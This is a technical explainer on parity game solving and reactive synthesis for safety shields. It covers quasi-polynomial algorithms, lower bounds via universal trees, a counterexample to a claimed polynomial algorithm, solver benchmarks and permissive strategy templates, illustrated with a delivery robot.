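| Priorities | Exponent d | Exponent d/2 | Exponent d/3 | Exponent log d + 6 |
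|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 64 | 64 | 32 | 21.3 | 12 |
| 256 | 256 | 128 | 85.3 | 14 |

By this comparison, the new bound is smaller than d/3 only when there are more than about 33 priorities. But the new bound counts many summaries that can never occur, and excluding them lowers it most when there are few priorities.

### When there are few priorities

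Leaving aside empty slots, the numbers in a summary never decrease from a lower slot to a higher one. A non-decreasing sequence can be encoded as a set. For example, adding 0, 1 and 2 to the numbers 2, 2 and 4 gives the set {2, 3, 6}, from which one can reconstruct the sequence. With about log N slots and at most log N priorities, each such set is a subset of a set with about 2 log N elements, so there are about 2^(2 log N) = N² of them. Recording which slots are empty takes one more bit per slot, which multiplies the count by another factor of N. This gives about N³ summaries, N⁴ positions in the new game and N⁵ moves.

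So if d is at most log N, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, O(N⁵). Without the ordering, there could be about (log N)^(log N) summaries in this case, which grows faster than any polynomial. In the four-position game, three slots below the top one and four priorities would allow 5³ = 125 summaries, but only 63 are in order. Gimbert and Ibsen-Jensen's exact count improves the running time for d = log N to about N^2.54 times the number of moves in the parity game.

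Chatterjee pointed out to Calude and colleagues that the same count gives a bound of O(2^d × N⁴) for all d and N. For any fixed number of priorities d, this bound is a polynomial of degree 4 in N, whereas the degree in all earlier bounds increased with d.

Games from automata often fall into this range. For a nondeterministic automaton with 10 states, Piterman's bound was 7.3 × 10^16 states but only 20 priorities. The logarithm of that state count is about 56, so a worst-case automaton has far fewer priorities than the condition allows. An environment model also helps, because it adds positions but no priorities. The delivery robot's game has 24 million positions, and a game of that size would satisfy the condition with up to 24 priorities.

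Synthesis from a formula still takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, because the 2017 algorithms speed up only the last step, solving the parity game. Even the polynomial bound, N⁵, is not a practical estimate of how long solvers take on actual synthesis problems. For 24 million positions, it is about 8 × 10^36.

### Getting the strategy as well

A shield that guarantees progress needs a winning strategy as well as the winning region. In the four-position game, every position is in the agent's winning region, but the agent loses if it always moves from c to a.

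Calude and colleagues find a strategy by eliminating moves. They take a position where the agent's side has several moves, forbid about half of them, and solve the game again. If the agent's side still wins, they discard the forbidden half. Otherwise they discard the other half. After about N log N rounds, one move remains per position, and the total time is O(N^(log d + 7) × log N).

There may be no easy way to obtain the strategy from the winning region. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (Dorfman and Zwick, 2026) cites a result by Friedmann that finding a player's winning strategy in a parity game is as hard as solving a parity game from scratch, up to polynomial factors, even when that player is known to win from every position.

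### Better use of memory

The original algorithm needs quasi-polynomial memory as well as time because it builds the whole new game. Two papers from the same year reduced the memory to little more than linear in N. The algorithm by Fearnley and colleagues processes plays backwards and attaches one summary to each position, as with progress measures. It raises these summaries until they are consistent, so it never stores the new game. Fearnley and colleagues also constructed games on which both their algorithm and the original reach their quasi-polynomial worst case. Only one player has choices in these games, so the difficulty doesn't come from the conflict between the players.

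Jurdziński and Lazić instead compressed the old progress measures. One can read a label's counters as directions in a tree. The counter for the highest odd priority selects a branch at the root, the next counter selects a branch below it, and so on for about d/2 levels. The labels that a game needs form a tree with at most N leaves. Small progress measures contain every counter in full, but in a tree with so few leaves, the path to each leaf can be encoded more briefly.

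At each branching point, the branch that contains the middle leaf gets no bits at all. Addresses in the branches to its left start with 0 at that level, and those to its right start with 1. Each of these two groups has at most half the leaves, so every bit at least halves the number of leaves left to distinguish. A complete address therefore needs at most log N bits, spread over all d/2 levels. There are at most

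N × C(log N + d/2, log N)

such addresses, where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x, and log N is rounded down. This number is quasi-polynomial. Since each position stores only its current address, the memory is O(N × log N × log d).

### Other quasi-polynomial algorithms

Lehtinen's register games give the agent's side a set of registers. Each register stores the highest priority since its last reset, and the agent's side decides when to reset it. A reset produces a new priority that depends on the register's rank and on whether the stored priority was even or odd. Lehtinen proved that log N + 1 registers are always enough. With k registers, the result is a parity game with O(d^k × N) positions and 2k + 1 priorities. This game is larger than the original, but its number of priorities is only logarithmic in N, so the solver needs only time polynomial in the game's size.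 Calude and colleagues note that even pre-2017 algorithms would solve it in quasi-polynomial time.

Parys's *Parity Games* (2019) modifies Zielonka's algorithm. The repeated recursive calls in Zielonka's algorithm find separate regions that the environment wins, and at most one of these regions can contain more than half the positions. Parys's version therefore searches for regions of at most half the current size limit in all but one of its calls, which uses the full limit. The limit can be halved only about log N times, so the total running time is quasi-polynomial. The original algorithm repeats full searches and takes exponential time in the worst case.

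### Why these methods stop short of polynomial time

*Universal trees grow inside separating automata* (Czerwiński and colleagues, 2019) proves that play summaries, progress measures and register games share a limit. It describes all three as ways of constructing a separating automaton, which reads a play on any game with N positions and d priorities. The automaton must accept if every cycle in the game's graph has an even highest priority, and reject if every cycle has an odd one. Otherwise it may do either. Combining the automaton with the parity game gives a simpler game that one backward pass can solve. The play summaries and their update rule form such an automaton.

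Czerwiński and colleagues show that every separating automaton contains a universal tree, a tree that includes every tree of a given height with at most N leaves. For example, in trees with three leaves and two levels below the root, the root's branches can carry the leaves in groups of 3, 2 + 1, 1 + 2 or 1 + 1 + 1. A tree whose three branches carry 1, 3 and 1 leaves includes all four, since each can be obtained by deleting leaves and branches. It has five leaves, while the complete tree with three branches at every point has nine. No universal tree is smaller here, because 1 + 1 + 1 requires three branches and the group of 3 requires a branch with three leaves.

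The same reasoning works for taller trees. Let g(N, h) be the number of leaves in the smallest universal tree with h levels for N leaves. Some of the trees it has to include carry k leaves on every lowest branch. To fit them all, it needs at least g(N/k, h − 1) lowest branches with k or more leaves, rounding N/k down. Adding this up for every k gives

g(N, h) ≥ g(N, h − 1) + g(N/2, h − 1) + g(N/3, h − 1) + … + g(1, h − 1).

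For N = 3 and h = 2, the sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, as in the example. In general, the sum implies at least C(log N + h − 1, log N) leaves, again with log N rounded down. For h = d/2, this bound is within a factor of about N of the number of addresses in Jurdziński and Lazić's construction. If d grows in proportion to N, the bound grows faster than any polynomial in N.

So no better encoding of summaries or counters can make these methods polynomial. The result doesn't rule out a polynomial algorithm of another kind. A separating automaton has to work for every game of a given size, but a faster algorithm might exploit the particular graph it is solving.

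### A claimed polynomial algorithm that fails

In *Attractors Is All You Need*, van der Heijden (2025) announced an algorithm that takes O(N² × (N + E)) steps for a game with E moves. It repeatedly computes a region that one player supposedly wins and removes it from the game. It doesn't use a separating automaton, so the lower bound wouldn't apply. However, the algorithm as printed gives the wrong winner for a game with five positions. In van der Heijden's convention, the player Even wins if the *lowest* recurring priority is even, and otherwise Odd wins.

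| Position | Priority | Possible next positions |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | q or r (Even chooses) |
| q | 0 | s |
| r | 2 | p |
| s | 3 | t |
| t | 3 | s |

Odd wins from every position. If Even moves from p to q, the play ends up alternating between s and t, where the only priority is 3. If Even always moves to r, the play alternates between p and r, and the lowest recurring priority is 1.

The algorithm first looks for a region that Even wins, starting from the positions with even priorities, q and r. It adds p because Even can move from there to either of them. Since p has an odd priority, it could let Odd win there, but the algorithm keeps it because Even can move from p to q, which has the lower priority 0. In the next round, the algorithm removes q because the play leaves the region from there. It doesn't check again whether p can stay without q. It stops with p and r and declares that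 Even wins from both, although the only cycle between them has lowest priority 1.

This contradicts the paper's theorem that every region found this way belongs to the player it is awarded to. Repeating the check in every round would avoid the error in this game, but van der Heijden's proofs don't cover that version. Emerson and Jutla's 1991 question therefore remains open. Papers from October 2026 still refer only to quasi-polynomial algorithms for parity games.

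### Games with chance and average costs

The largest recent advances concern harder games, such as mean-payoff games, in which every move has a payoff and the players compete over the long-run average. Parity games are a special case, because we can give each visit to priority p the payoff (−N)^p. In the four-position game, the payoffs at a, b, c and d are then −4, 16, −64 and 256, so the average is (−4 + 16)/2 = 6 on the cycle a–b and −34 on the cycle a–c. In general, the payoff for the highest priority on a cycle outweighs all the others combined, so the average is positive exactly when that priority is even.

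Until 2026, the best algorithms for mean-payoff games took either randomized subexponential time or time that grew in proportion to the largest payoff. The payoffs in this translation go up to N^d, so the second kind did not help with parity games. Dorfman and Zwick report that the 2017 techniques did not seem to significantly improve algorithms for mean-payoff games, and that new techniques were probably needed.

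In October 2026, OpenAI found quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games, which are listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's selection from the OpenAI release. One of the algorithms solves mean-payoff parity games, which combine the mean-payoff and parity conditions. Such a game could require the delivery robot to keep visiting both depots while limiting its average energy use. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) describes the full release as 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems. In a note added to their paper, Dorfman and Zwick point out that a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games is still missing.

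In the same month, Soleymani and Farina (2026) solved a more general problem that covers games with chance in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. An ℓ∞ contraction is a function from a k-dimensional cube to itself that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most 1 − γ, where γ > 0. The distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate. Such a function leaves exactly one point unchanged, called its fixed point.

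Solving a simple stochastic game can be reduced to finding a fixed point of a function. Each position in the game belongs to the agent's side, the environment or chance, and the agent's side wants to reach a target. The function acts on points with one coordinate per position, which represents the probability of reaching the target from there. It replaces each coordinate with the highest value among the next positions if the agent's side moves, the lowest if the environment moves, and the average if chance moves. It then shrinks the result slightly, by an amount that depends on γ. The fixed point approximates the winning probabilities closely enough to recover them exactly. Applying the function repeatedly leads to the fixed point, but this can take exponentially many rounds because γ can be exponentially small.

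Soleymani and Farina's algorithm keeps a cube that is certain to contain the fixed point. In every round, it moves one of the two opposite faces inward in each dimension, by an eighth of the cube's width. At least one of the two is always far enough from the fixed point. To find out which, the algorithm divides the coordinates into two halves and solves a smaller problem for each. This gives reliable answers only when the fixed point is extremely close to a face, so the algorithm combines many such answers by majority vote. To come within ε of the fixed point takes at most

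(log(1/(γε)))^(O(log² k))

steps. When the required accuracy has polynomially many bits, this is 2^O(log³ k), while the previous best bound had roughly √k in the exponent.

The result extends to stochastic parity games, in which an agent, an opponent and chance all influence the play. Phalakarn and Hasuo (2026), in *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games*, note that these games are equivalent to stochastic reachability games up to polynomial factors. Synthesizing a shield would require solving such a game if one cart moved at random, another had to be treated as an opponent, and the aim was to maximize the probability of completing deliveries forever.

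For parity games without chance, the new bound is weaker than the 2017 bound because its exponent grows like log² N instead of log d. But a polynomial-time algorithm for these fixed points would solve parity games with and without chance in polynomial time.

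## Did the quasi-polynomial algorithms make synthesis faster?

They didn't in the worst case. From a formula of length n, the standard chain can produce a game with N = 2^(2^O(n)) positions and d = 2^O(n) priorities, for which the older bound N^d is doubly exponential in n. So is the 2017 bound:

N^(log d + 6) = 2^(2^O(n) × O(n)) = 2^(2^O(n))

The 2017 algorithm replaces the factor d = 2^O(n) in the exponent with O(n). The other factor, log N, is also 2^O(n), so the exponent remains 2^O(n) and only the hidden constant changes.

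If all the hidden constants are 1 and n = 10, N is 2^1,024 and d is 1,024. The older bound is then 2^1,048,576 steps, and the 2017 bound is 2^16,384. Since d is no larger than log N, the polynomial bound N^5 also applies, which lowers the figure to 2^5,120. But writing the game down requires 2^1,024 steps, so this chain would still take doubly exponential time even with a linear-time algorithm for parity games.

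With few priorities, the 2017 bound is higher than the older ones. Its exponent, log d + 6, roughly equals the d/2 of small progress measures at about twenty priorities, where the values are 10.3 and 10. The 2017 algorithm also has a bound of O(2^d × N^4), which is lower than N^(d/2) from nine priorities on in a game with 24 million positions, like the delivery robot's.

### How many priorities games have

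The robot's automaton has two priorities, and would still have two with a hundred depots. Adding a rule that c must hold from some point on raises the number to three: 3 for a step at which c fails, 2 for a completed round, and 1 for everything else.

Conditional rules need more priorities. The conjunction of ten rules of the form G F p → G F q, each with its own p and q, has length 79 and needs 21 priorities. A deterministic parity automaton for this formula also needs at least 10! = 3,628,800 states, because the automaton has to keep the ten rules in an order that changes during the run. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 22, so the number of priorities is still below log N.

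Games from verification problems mostly have very few priorities. *Priority Promotion with Parysian flair* (Benerecetti, Dell'Erba and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used collection of them. The collection's 216 equivalence-checking games, used to check whether two processes behave alike, have at most two priorities, although the largest have around 10 million positions. The 313 model-checking games have up to four. Another 192 games come from deciding whether formulas of LTL and other logics are satisfiable or valid, and a few have as many as 20. Benerecetti and colleagues expect synthesis problems to have more priorities than the model-checking and equivalence-checking games.

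### Which solvers win

In early 2018, van Dijk's *Oink* compared five algorithms within a single program. The 949 test games were the same model-checking and equivalence-checking games plus 420 random games. Each algorithm had 15 minutes per game, and a timeout counted as 30 minutes.

| Algorithm | Model checking | Equivalence checking | Random games | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority promotion | 82 s | 382 s | 12 s | 0 |
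| Zielonka's recursive algorithm | 78 s | 393 s | 10 s | 0 |
| Strategy improvement | 231 s | 2,440 s | 689 s | 0 |
| Small progress measures | 1,007 s | 3,079 s | 156,885 s | 87 |
| Quasi-polynomial progress measures | 59,559 s | 60,728 s | 62,104 s | 95 |

Strategy improvement starts with some strategy and repeatedly switches to better moves. The last row shows the algorithm by Fearnley and colleagues, which took nearly 400 times as long in total as priority promotion. Timeouts account for most of that time, but it still averaged 13 seconds on the 854 games it solved. On the random games, it had fewer timeouts than small progress measures, 33 compared with 87.

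Priority promotion is a refinement of Zielonka's algorithm. When it finds a region in which one player wins every play that stays inside, it can raise the region's priority to merge it with a region from a distant level of the recursion. *Solving Parity Games via Priority Promotion* (Benerecetti, Dell'Erba and Mogavero, 2016) introduced the algorithm and proved a time bound with d − 1 in the exponent. The best algorithm known at the time had a far smaller d/3 there, yet priority promotion had the lowest total time in van Dijk's test.

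Better programming also made solving much faster. Zielonka's algorithm in PGSolver, an older program that researchers often used for comparisons, took 175,547 seconds for the 949 games and timed out on 83 of them. In a separate run without some of the preprocessing, van Dijk's version of the same algorithm took 566 seconds and had no timeouts, making it about 300 times as fast. Van Dijk's version avoids copying the game for every recursive call, sorts the positions by priority in advance, and replaces the recursion with a stack.

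Later quasi-polynomial algorithms came much closer. Benerecetti and colleagues combined priority promotion with Parys's quasi-polynomial version of Zielonka's algorithm and tested the hybrid on 1,012 games. The time limit was 40 seconds for equivalence checking and 10 seconds for everything else. The table gives total times for four solvers and the share of timeouts for two others, which use the progress measures of Fearnley and colleagues and of Jurdziński and Lazić.

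| Games | Zielonka | Priority promotion | Parys, improved | Hybrid | Timeouts, Fearnley et al. | Timeouts, Jurdziński and Lazić |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 313 model checking | 27 s | 20 s | 42 s | 64 s | 36.4% | 22% |
| 216 equivalence checking | 203 s | 138 s | 208 s | 281 s | 27.3% | 28.2% |
| 192 decision problems | 13 s | 12 s | 67 s | 14 s | 26.5% | 11% |
| 291 synthetic | 1.5 s | 2.2 s | 8.6 s | 4.0 s | 92.4% | 78% |

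The first four solvers had no timeouts. The older algorithms were fastest in every class, but the hybrid came close to them on the decision problems, which have the most priorities among the practical games. Benerecetti and colleagues then generated random games with 10,000 to 100,000 positions and a quarter as many priorities. The improved version of Parys's algorithm reached the 25-second limit on some of the smallest of these, while the hybrid performed much like the older algorithms.

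### Why the bad cases are rare

Zielonka's algorithm takes exponential time only if a game has many priorities and, in most levels of the recursion, the first call finds only a small winning region for the opponent, so the second call starts again on nearly the whole game. With two priorities, the recursion is only two levels deep, and the worst case is polynomial.

Researchers have built families of games that meet both conditions. On a family built by Gazda, Zielonka's algorithm takes time at least proportional to 2^(N/3), which doubles with every three positions added. Such games need a precise arrangement of priorities and moves at every level, and there is no reason to expect a translation from a specification to produce it. Random games don't usually have it either. In *A Recursive Approach to Solving Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time*, Lehtinen, Parys and colleagues (2022) generated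 random games with up to 2,000 positions and as many priorities as positions. When each position had many possible moves, Zielonka's algorithm always finished in fewer than 15 recursive calls.

This has been observed on the games people have tried, but nobody has proved that a new specification can't lead to a game that is slow to solve. Strategy improvement was a candidate for a polynomial-time algorithm for years, until Friedmann constructed games on which it takes exponential time.

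### What the better guarantee is worth

A quasi-polynomial bound limits a solver's running time on such games. Benerecetti and colleagues ran four solvers on a family designed to be hard for priority promotion. A dash means the solver produced no result.

| Positions | Priority promotion | Parys, improved | Zielonka | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 0.18 s | 0.21 s | 0.00 s | 0.00 s |
| 278 | 7.70 s | 4.54 s | 0.03 s | 0.00 s |
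| 410 | – | 51.13 s | 0.17 s | 0.00 s |
| 750 | – | – | 11.25 s | 0.01 s |
| 958 | – | – | – | 0.02 s |

Priority promotion, which solved games with millions of positions in seconds, fails here on a game with 410 positions. The hybrid needs 2,952 iterations for the largest game in the table, while Zielonka's algorithm needs 47 million for the game before it. A quasi-polynomial bound alone doesn't guarantee better performance at these sizes, since the improved version of Parys's algorithm does worse than Zielonka's.

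Lehtinen and colleagues found that two quasi-polynomial variants of Zielonka's algorithm needed fewer recursive calls than the original on Gazda's family of games, which is built to be hard for the original, once the games had about 50 positions. The gap then grew exponentially with size. On random games with few moves per position, the variants generally needed several orders of magnitude more calls than the original, and the variant with the better proven bound was the slower of the two.

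Lehtinen and colleagues prove that the better variant solves a game with E moves in time

O(E × N^(4.9 + 2 log(1 + d/(2 log N)))).

When d is much smaller than log N, the last term in the exponent is close to zero, so the bound is about E × N^4.9 regardless of d. For 24 million positions and 20 priorities, the exponent of N is 5.9, compared with 10 for small progress measures. So with a moderate number of priorities, the quasi-polynomial algorithms have a polynomial worst-case bound that the older algorithms lack, even if the older ones usually finish sooner.

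The winning strategy a shield gets from the hybrid could in principle be incomplete, because the hybrid identifies part of the winning regions by elimination, without constructing moves for the positions there. In all of Benerecetti and colleagues' experiments, that part was empty and the strategies were complete.

### Where the time goes in full LTL synthesis

Tools for LTL synthesis improved greatly around 2017, but not because of the quasi-polynomial algorithms. Strix, a new tool, won every official category of the LTL track in *The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* (2019). In *SemML*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of Strix's approach to direct translations from LTL, which produce deterministic automata orders of magnitude smaller than before. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* reports that more tools solved more benchmarks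 in every year from 2018 to 2021.

In 2025, the tool ltlsynt won the LTL tracks. SemML uses machine learning to decide which part of the game to build first. In 2024 it won the track for deciding whether a controller exists, and in 2025 it came second after new benchmarks triggered an easily fixed crash. In *SemML 2.0*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) later ran a new version of SemML and its competitors on all 1,585 benchmarks from 2025, with the competition's limit of 30 minutes each. They also included Strix, which stopped competing in 2023.

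| Tool | Decided whether a controller exists | Completed the synthesis task with a circuit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,375 | 37 |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | 1,273 | 88 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,330 | 16 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,213 | 106 |

All the tools solved the same 924 benchmarks in under 10 seconds, and none solved another 128. Only the remaining few hundred benchmarks distinguish the tools, so a lead of several dozen is large. On benchmarks that took at least one tool more than 30 seconds, SemML 2.0 was on average 2.6 times as fast as Strix and 3.9 times as fast as ltlsynt.

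The last column roughly measures the work needed to produce the circuit. SemML and Strix already have a winning strategy when they decide that a controller exists, so they only have to write it out as a circuit. Much of this work goes into making the circuit small. In a fast mode that skips the most time-consuming reductions, SemML 2.0 solved 1,392 benchmarks instead of 1,375, but its circuits were roughly 1.7 times as large, according to the competition's quality score.

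Translation and game solving are harder to separate, because SemML and Strix alternate between them. They build part of the automaton, turn it into part of a game, and try to solve that part, counting every unexplored position as a loss for the player they are testing. If that player wins, the tools can skip the rest of the automaton; otherwise, they build more of it. Ltlsynt constructs the whole automaton but first checks for obvious strategies. Křetínský and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that constructing the automaton is usually the biggest bottleneck, though they don't break down the running time by stage.

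The changes that helped SemML most support this. The first version merges game positions that have the same moves and priorities, which reduced one game from 19 million positions in Strix to 60,000. SemML could then solve the next larger benchmark in that family, which Strix couldn't. In the second version, a better variable order in the decision diagrams that represent formulas was a key factor in solving a whole family of benchmarks. Machine learning had little effect on how many of the competition's benchmarks the first version solved, since it added ten but lost nine that SemML solved without it. SemML's main successes came from building smaller games or building games faster, which left less solving for a faster algorithm to speed up.

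### How far this applies to shields

Unlike most shield problems, the competition's benchmarks have no separate environment model. Most benchmarks come in families with a parameter, such as the number of clients that share a resource, and raising it by one often more than doubles the number of states. A family therefore tends to have many easy members, a few that are hard but within the tools' capacity, and then only members far too large to solve. In many of the families where a controller exists, it is an arbiter that grants access to clients, and a tool has to explore nearly all the states to find it. Many families with no controller are copies of these with a contradiction hidden at some depth, which favours tools that search deep in one direction.

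Most of the size of a shield's game usually comes from the environment model, as in the delivery robot example. The equivalence-checking games are a closer match to shield games, with up to about 10 million positions and at most two priorities. Priority promotion solved these in 0.63 seconds on average, Zielonka's algorithm in 0.94 and the hybrid in 1.3. Solving the game may take a larger share of the total time for a shield than in the competition, but the older algorithms are already polynomial when there are only two priorities.

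A shield's specification would need many more priorities to benefit from the 2017 bounds. The ten conditional rules would give it 21 priorities, but their automaton has at least 3.6 million states. Combining that automaton with the robot's 8 million model states could produce a game with 2.9 × 10^13 positions, and the program would run out of memory before it could start solving the game.

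## What does it cost to leave the agent free while still guaranteeing progress?

The solvers compared so far compute only the winning region and one winning strategy. A shield that enforced that strategy would keep its guarantee but choose every move for the agent. To interfere less, a shield needs a description of many winning strategies. The winning region describes all of them for safety objectives, but no complete description of that kind exists for progress, and each substitute leaves out some strategies or sets a deadline.

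### Safety has a most permissive strategy, progress has none

Suppose that a strategy may allow several moves at a position instead of choosing one. It wins if every play that uses only allowed moves wins. It is most permissive if it also allows every play that any other winning strategy allows. In a safety game, the rule that Alshiekh and colleagues use for their shields, to allow exactly the moves that stay in the winning region whatever the environment does next, gives the most permissive strategy. The proof has two parts:

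- The strategy wins. Every position in the winning region has at least one such move, because otherwise the environment could force a violation from there. The play therefore never gets stuck and never leaves the region, which contains no bad positions.
- The strategy omits nothing. Any other move lets the environment reach a position from which it can force a violation, so no winning strategy allows that move.

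Reading off the allowed moves takes time proportional to their number.

Some games have no most permissive winning strategy. In one such game, a robot moves between two positions, home with priority 1 and depot with priority 2. At home, it can wait or go to the depot, and from the depot it has to return home. To win, it must visit the depot infinitely often. The strategy "wait k turns, then go" wins for every k, so a most permissive strategy would have to allow one more turn of waiting after any number of turns. But then it would also allow the robot to wait forever, which loses.

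Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, proved more generally that a most permissive strategy exists only if every infinite path inside the winning region wins, which makes the game essentially a safety game. Suppose that some infinite path inside the region loses. For each finite beginning of this path, some winning strategy follows it that far and only then starts playing to win. A most permissive strategy would have to allow all these beginnings, and therefore the whole losing path, so it would not be winning.

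### Counters that set a deadline

Bernet and colleagues therefore set a weaker goal. They call a strategy permissive if it allows every play that any memoryless winning strategy allows. A strategy is memoryless if its moves depend only on the current position. To compute a permissive strategy, they turn the parity game into a safety game by adding counters.

As in small progress measures, each odd priority p has a counter with a maximum of n_p, the number of positions with that priority. The counter goes up by one whenever the play visits priority p and returns to zero whenever the play visits a higher priority. A visit that would push the counter past its maximum carries over to the counter for the next higher odd priority, as on an odometer. If there is no such counter, the agent's side loses.

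Under a memoryless winning strategy, the counters never overflow, because more than n_p visits to an odd priority p without a higher priority in between would close a loop that the environment could repeat forever to win. Conversely, if the highest priority that recurs forever is odd, the counters eventually overflow. Avoiding overflow is a safety objective, and its most permissive strategy is a permissive strategy for the original game.

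A game with N positions grows to about

N × (n₁ + 1) × (n₃ + 1) × (n₅ + 1) × …

positions. The delivery robot's game has 24 million positions, of which 16 million have priority 1, so the safety game has about 3.8 × 10^14. Each further odd priority adds another factor. If the robot also had to stay out of one particular cell from some point on, roughly 50,000 positions would have priority 3, and the safety game would have about 2 × 10^19 positions.

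In the robot's game, the counter measures the time since the last completed round, so its maximum is a deadline, like the cap K in bounded synthesis. A round takes 76 moves, plus a possible wait for the cart, so 16 million turns is far more than the robot needs. With a maximum of 100, the game has about 2.4 billion positions, and the agent has up to 25 turns to spare in each round. But a lower maximum can exclude some memoryless winning strategies, and if it is too low, no strategy remains.

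The shield can store one limit per position instead of the large game, because if the agent's side can win from a position with some counter values, it can also win from there with lower ones. At run time, the shield keeps the current count and allows a move only if the new count is within the limit at every position the move can lead to. For the robot, this takes 24 million limits of three bytes each, or 72 megabytes.

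The small progress measures algorithm computes these limits in O(N^(d/2 + 1)) time, which matched the best bound known in 2002 for finding the winning region alone. Permissiveness therefore did not increase the worst-case bound, although the number of steps can still be as large as the number of positions in the safety game. Bernet and colleagues also asked whether much less memory could suffice, since a polynomial amount would give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games. The 2019 lower bound on separating automata rules out a polynomial amount if the same memory has to work for all games of a given size.

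### Marking moves instead of counting

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, avoid deadlines by placing conditions on the whole infinite play. Their strategy templates mark the agent's moves in three ways:

- The agent must never take an unsafe move.
- It may take a co-live move only finitely often.
- A live group is a set of moves, possibly from different positions. If the play visits the starting position of any of them infinitely often, the agent must take at least one move from the group infinitely often.

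In the game with home and depot, one live group containing only the move to the depot is enough. The agent may wait for any finite time, which can differ on each visit, but it may not wait forever.

This is consistent with the impossibility proof, which is about strategies that list the allowed moves at each moment. A template gives no such list for progress, so it doesn't determine when the shield should step in. The shield needs a separate rule for that. For example, the STARs shield of Anand and colleagues shifts the agent's action probabilities towards the moves in live groups.

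For the delivery robot, the unsafe moves are those into the cart's cell and those that leave the robot with less charge than its distance to the nearest depot. The live groups are defined using a rank for each position, which is the number of moves the robot needs to reach the depot due next. If the robot has enough charge to get there, the rank is the distance to that depot, which is at most 38. Otherwise, it has to recharge at the other depot first. The distances to the two depots always add up to 38 on this grid, so the other depot is then at most 18 moves away, and the rank is at most 18 + 38 = 56. For example, if depot A is due and the robot has 12 levels of charge and is 30 moves from A and 8 from depot B, the rank is 8 + 38 = 46.

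For each rank and each depot that may be due, the template has up to two live groups. One contains the moves that lower the rank by one, and the other contains the waits at positions where the only such move is into the cart's cell. This makes at most 56 × 2 × 2 = 224 groups.

Every strategy following this template wins. Suppose instead that from some point on the robot never reaches the depot that is due, and take the lowest rank that recurs infinitely often. If the cart is in the way, the second group makes the robot wait infinitely often, and each time the cart has to move on. The first group then makes the robot lower its rank infinitely often, which contradicts the choice of the lowest rank. The template needs no co-live moves. A rule such as "from some point on, stay out of this cell" would make moves into that cell co-live.

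Computing the marks doesn't increase the worst-case cost of solving the game. A safety game with E moves takes O(E) time. If the agent must visit certain positions again and again, the algorithm works outwards from them layer by layer, grouping the moves that lead from each layer to the one before, which takes O(N × E) time. For parity games in general, the algorithm adds the marks during Zielonka's recursion, in N^(d + O(1)) time. A program can then find a single winning strategy in O(E) time by deleting the unsafe and co-live moves and taking the remaining moves at each position in turn.

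### Adding objectives one at a time

A program can also compute a separate template for each objective on the same game graph and apply all the marks together, instead of building one automaton for the whole specification. For the robot, it could compute one template for visits to depot A and one for visits to depot B, both on the 8 million states of the environment model. These two templates combine easily because they have the same unsafe moves and no co-live ones. The result needs no automaton state to remember which depot is due, but it is less precise. The agent has to keep making moves towards both depots, even one it has just visited.

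Combining templates for k objectives with priorities from 0 to 2d + 1 takes O(k × N^(2d + 3)) time. In the bound for GenZiel, a version of Zielonka's algorithm for several parity objectives, the exponents of the objectives add up. With five objectives and priorities from 0 to 3, the bounds are about 5 × N^5 for templates and 120 × E × N^10 for GenZiel. The template method has the smaller bound but doesn't always find the whole winning region, and the problem is already NP-complete for two parity objectives.

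Anand and colleagues compared their tool, PeSTel, with GenZiel on games derived from the synthesis competition's benchmarks. They split an existing winning condition into several objectives in 200 of the games and added random parity objectives in more than 1,400 others.

| Games | PeSTel, mean time | GenZiel, mean time | Games on which PeSTel was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conditions, all objectives at once | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% |
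| Random objectives, all at once | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% |
| Random objectives, one after another | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% |

In the first two rows, PeSTel is faster on most games but slower on average. It struggles with games where the winning region becomes empty, which GenZiel detects quickly but PeSTel detects only after solving most objectives separately. In the last row, GenZiel has to start again whenever an objective arrives, while PeSTel solves only the new one and adds its marks. Across all the tests, PeSTel exceeded the ten-second limit three times, and GenZiel never did. Anand and colleagues don't give the sizes of the games, and we can infer little from such short times about a game with 24 million positions.

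### Strategies that templates miss

Even for a single objective, a template can exclude a winning strategy. In a game with four positions, the agent must visit the position g again and again:

| Position | Who moves | Possible next positions |
|---|---|---|
| u | agent | g or v |
| v | environment | g or w |
| w | agent | g or u |
| g | agent | u |

The agent can win without memory by always moving from u to v and from w to g. The template has one live group, which contains the moves from u to g and from w to g. If the environment always moves from v to g, the agent visits u infinitely often but never takes either move in the group, so its strategy violates the template. A shield based on this template would sometimes force the agent to move from u to g although its own strategy wins. The permissive strategies of Bernet and colleagues include the agent's strategy because it is memoryless,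 but their counters exclude long finite delays that a template allows.

Such omissions matter more when templates are combined. In an example by Anand and colleagues, the first objective is to visit a position b only finitely often. The second is a parity objective in which b has priority 2, another position, a, has priority 0, and all others have priority 1. Staying at position a forever satisfies both objectives. But the template for the second objective leaves out this solution and requires moves towards b infinitely often, while the template for the first allows them only finitely often. The algorithm finds no winning positions, although the agent can win from every position.

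The algorithm first tries to repair such conflicts. It gives the conflicting positions the highest odd priority in every objective, so that the agent may visit them only finitely often, and then recomputes the templates. It repeats this for at most N² rounds. Every strategy that follows the final template wins, so a conflict can't produce a false guarantee, but it can make the shield stricter than necessary or prevent the algorithm from finding one.

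In response to this objection, Anand and colleagues report that PeSTel found the whole winning region in all their benchmark games. They also made random moves of the agent unavailable in more than 200 games, to simulate faults such as a motor failure. Even when 30% of the moves were faulty, most games had no conflict with the existing template.

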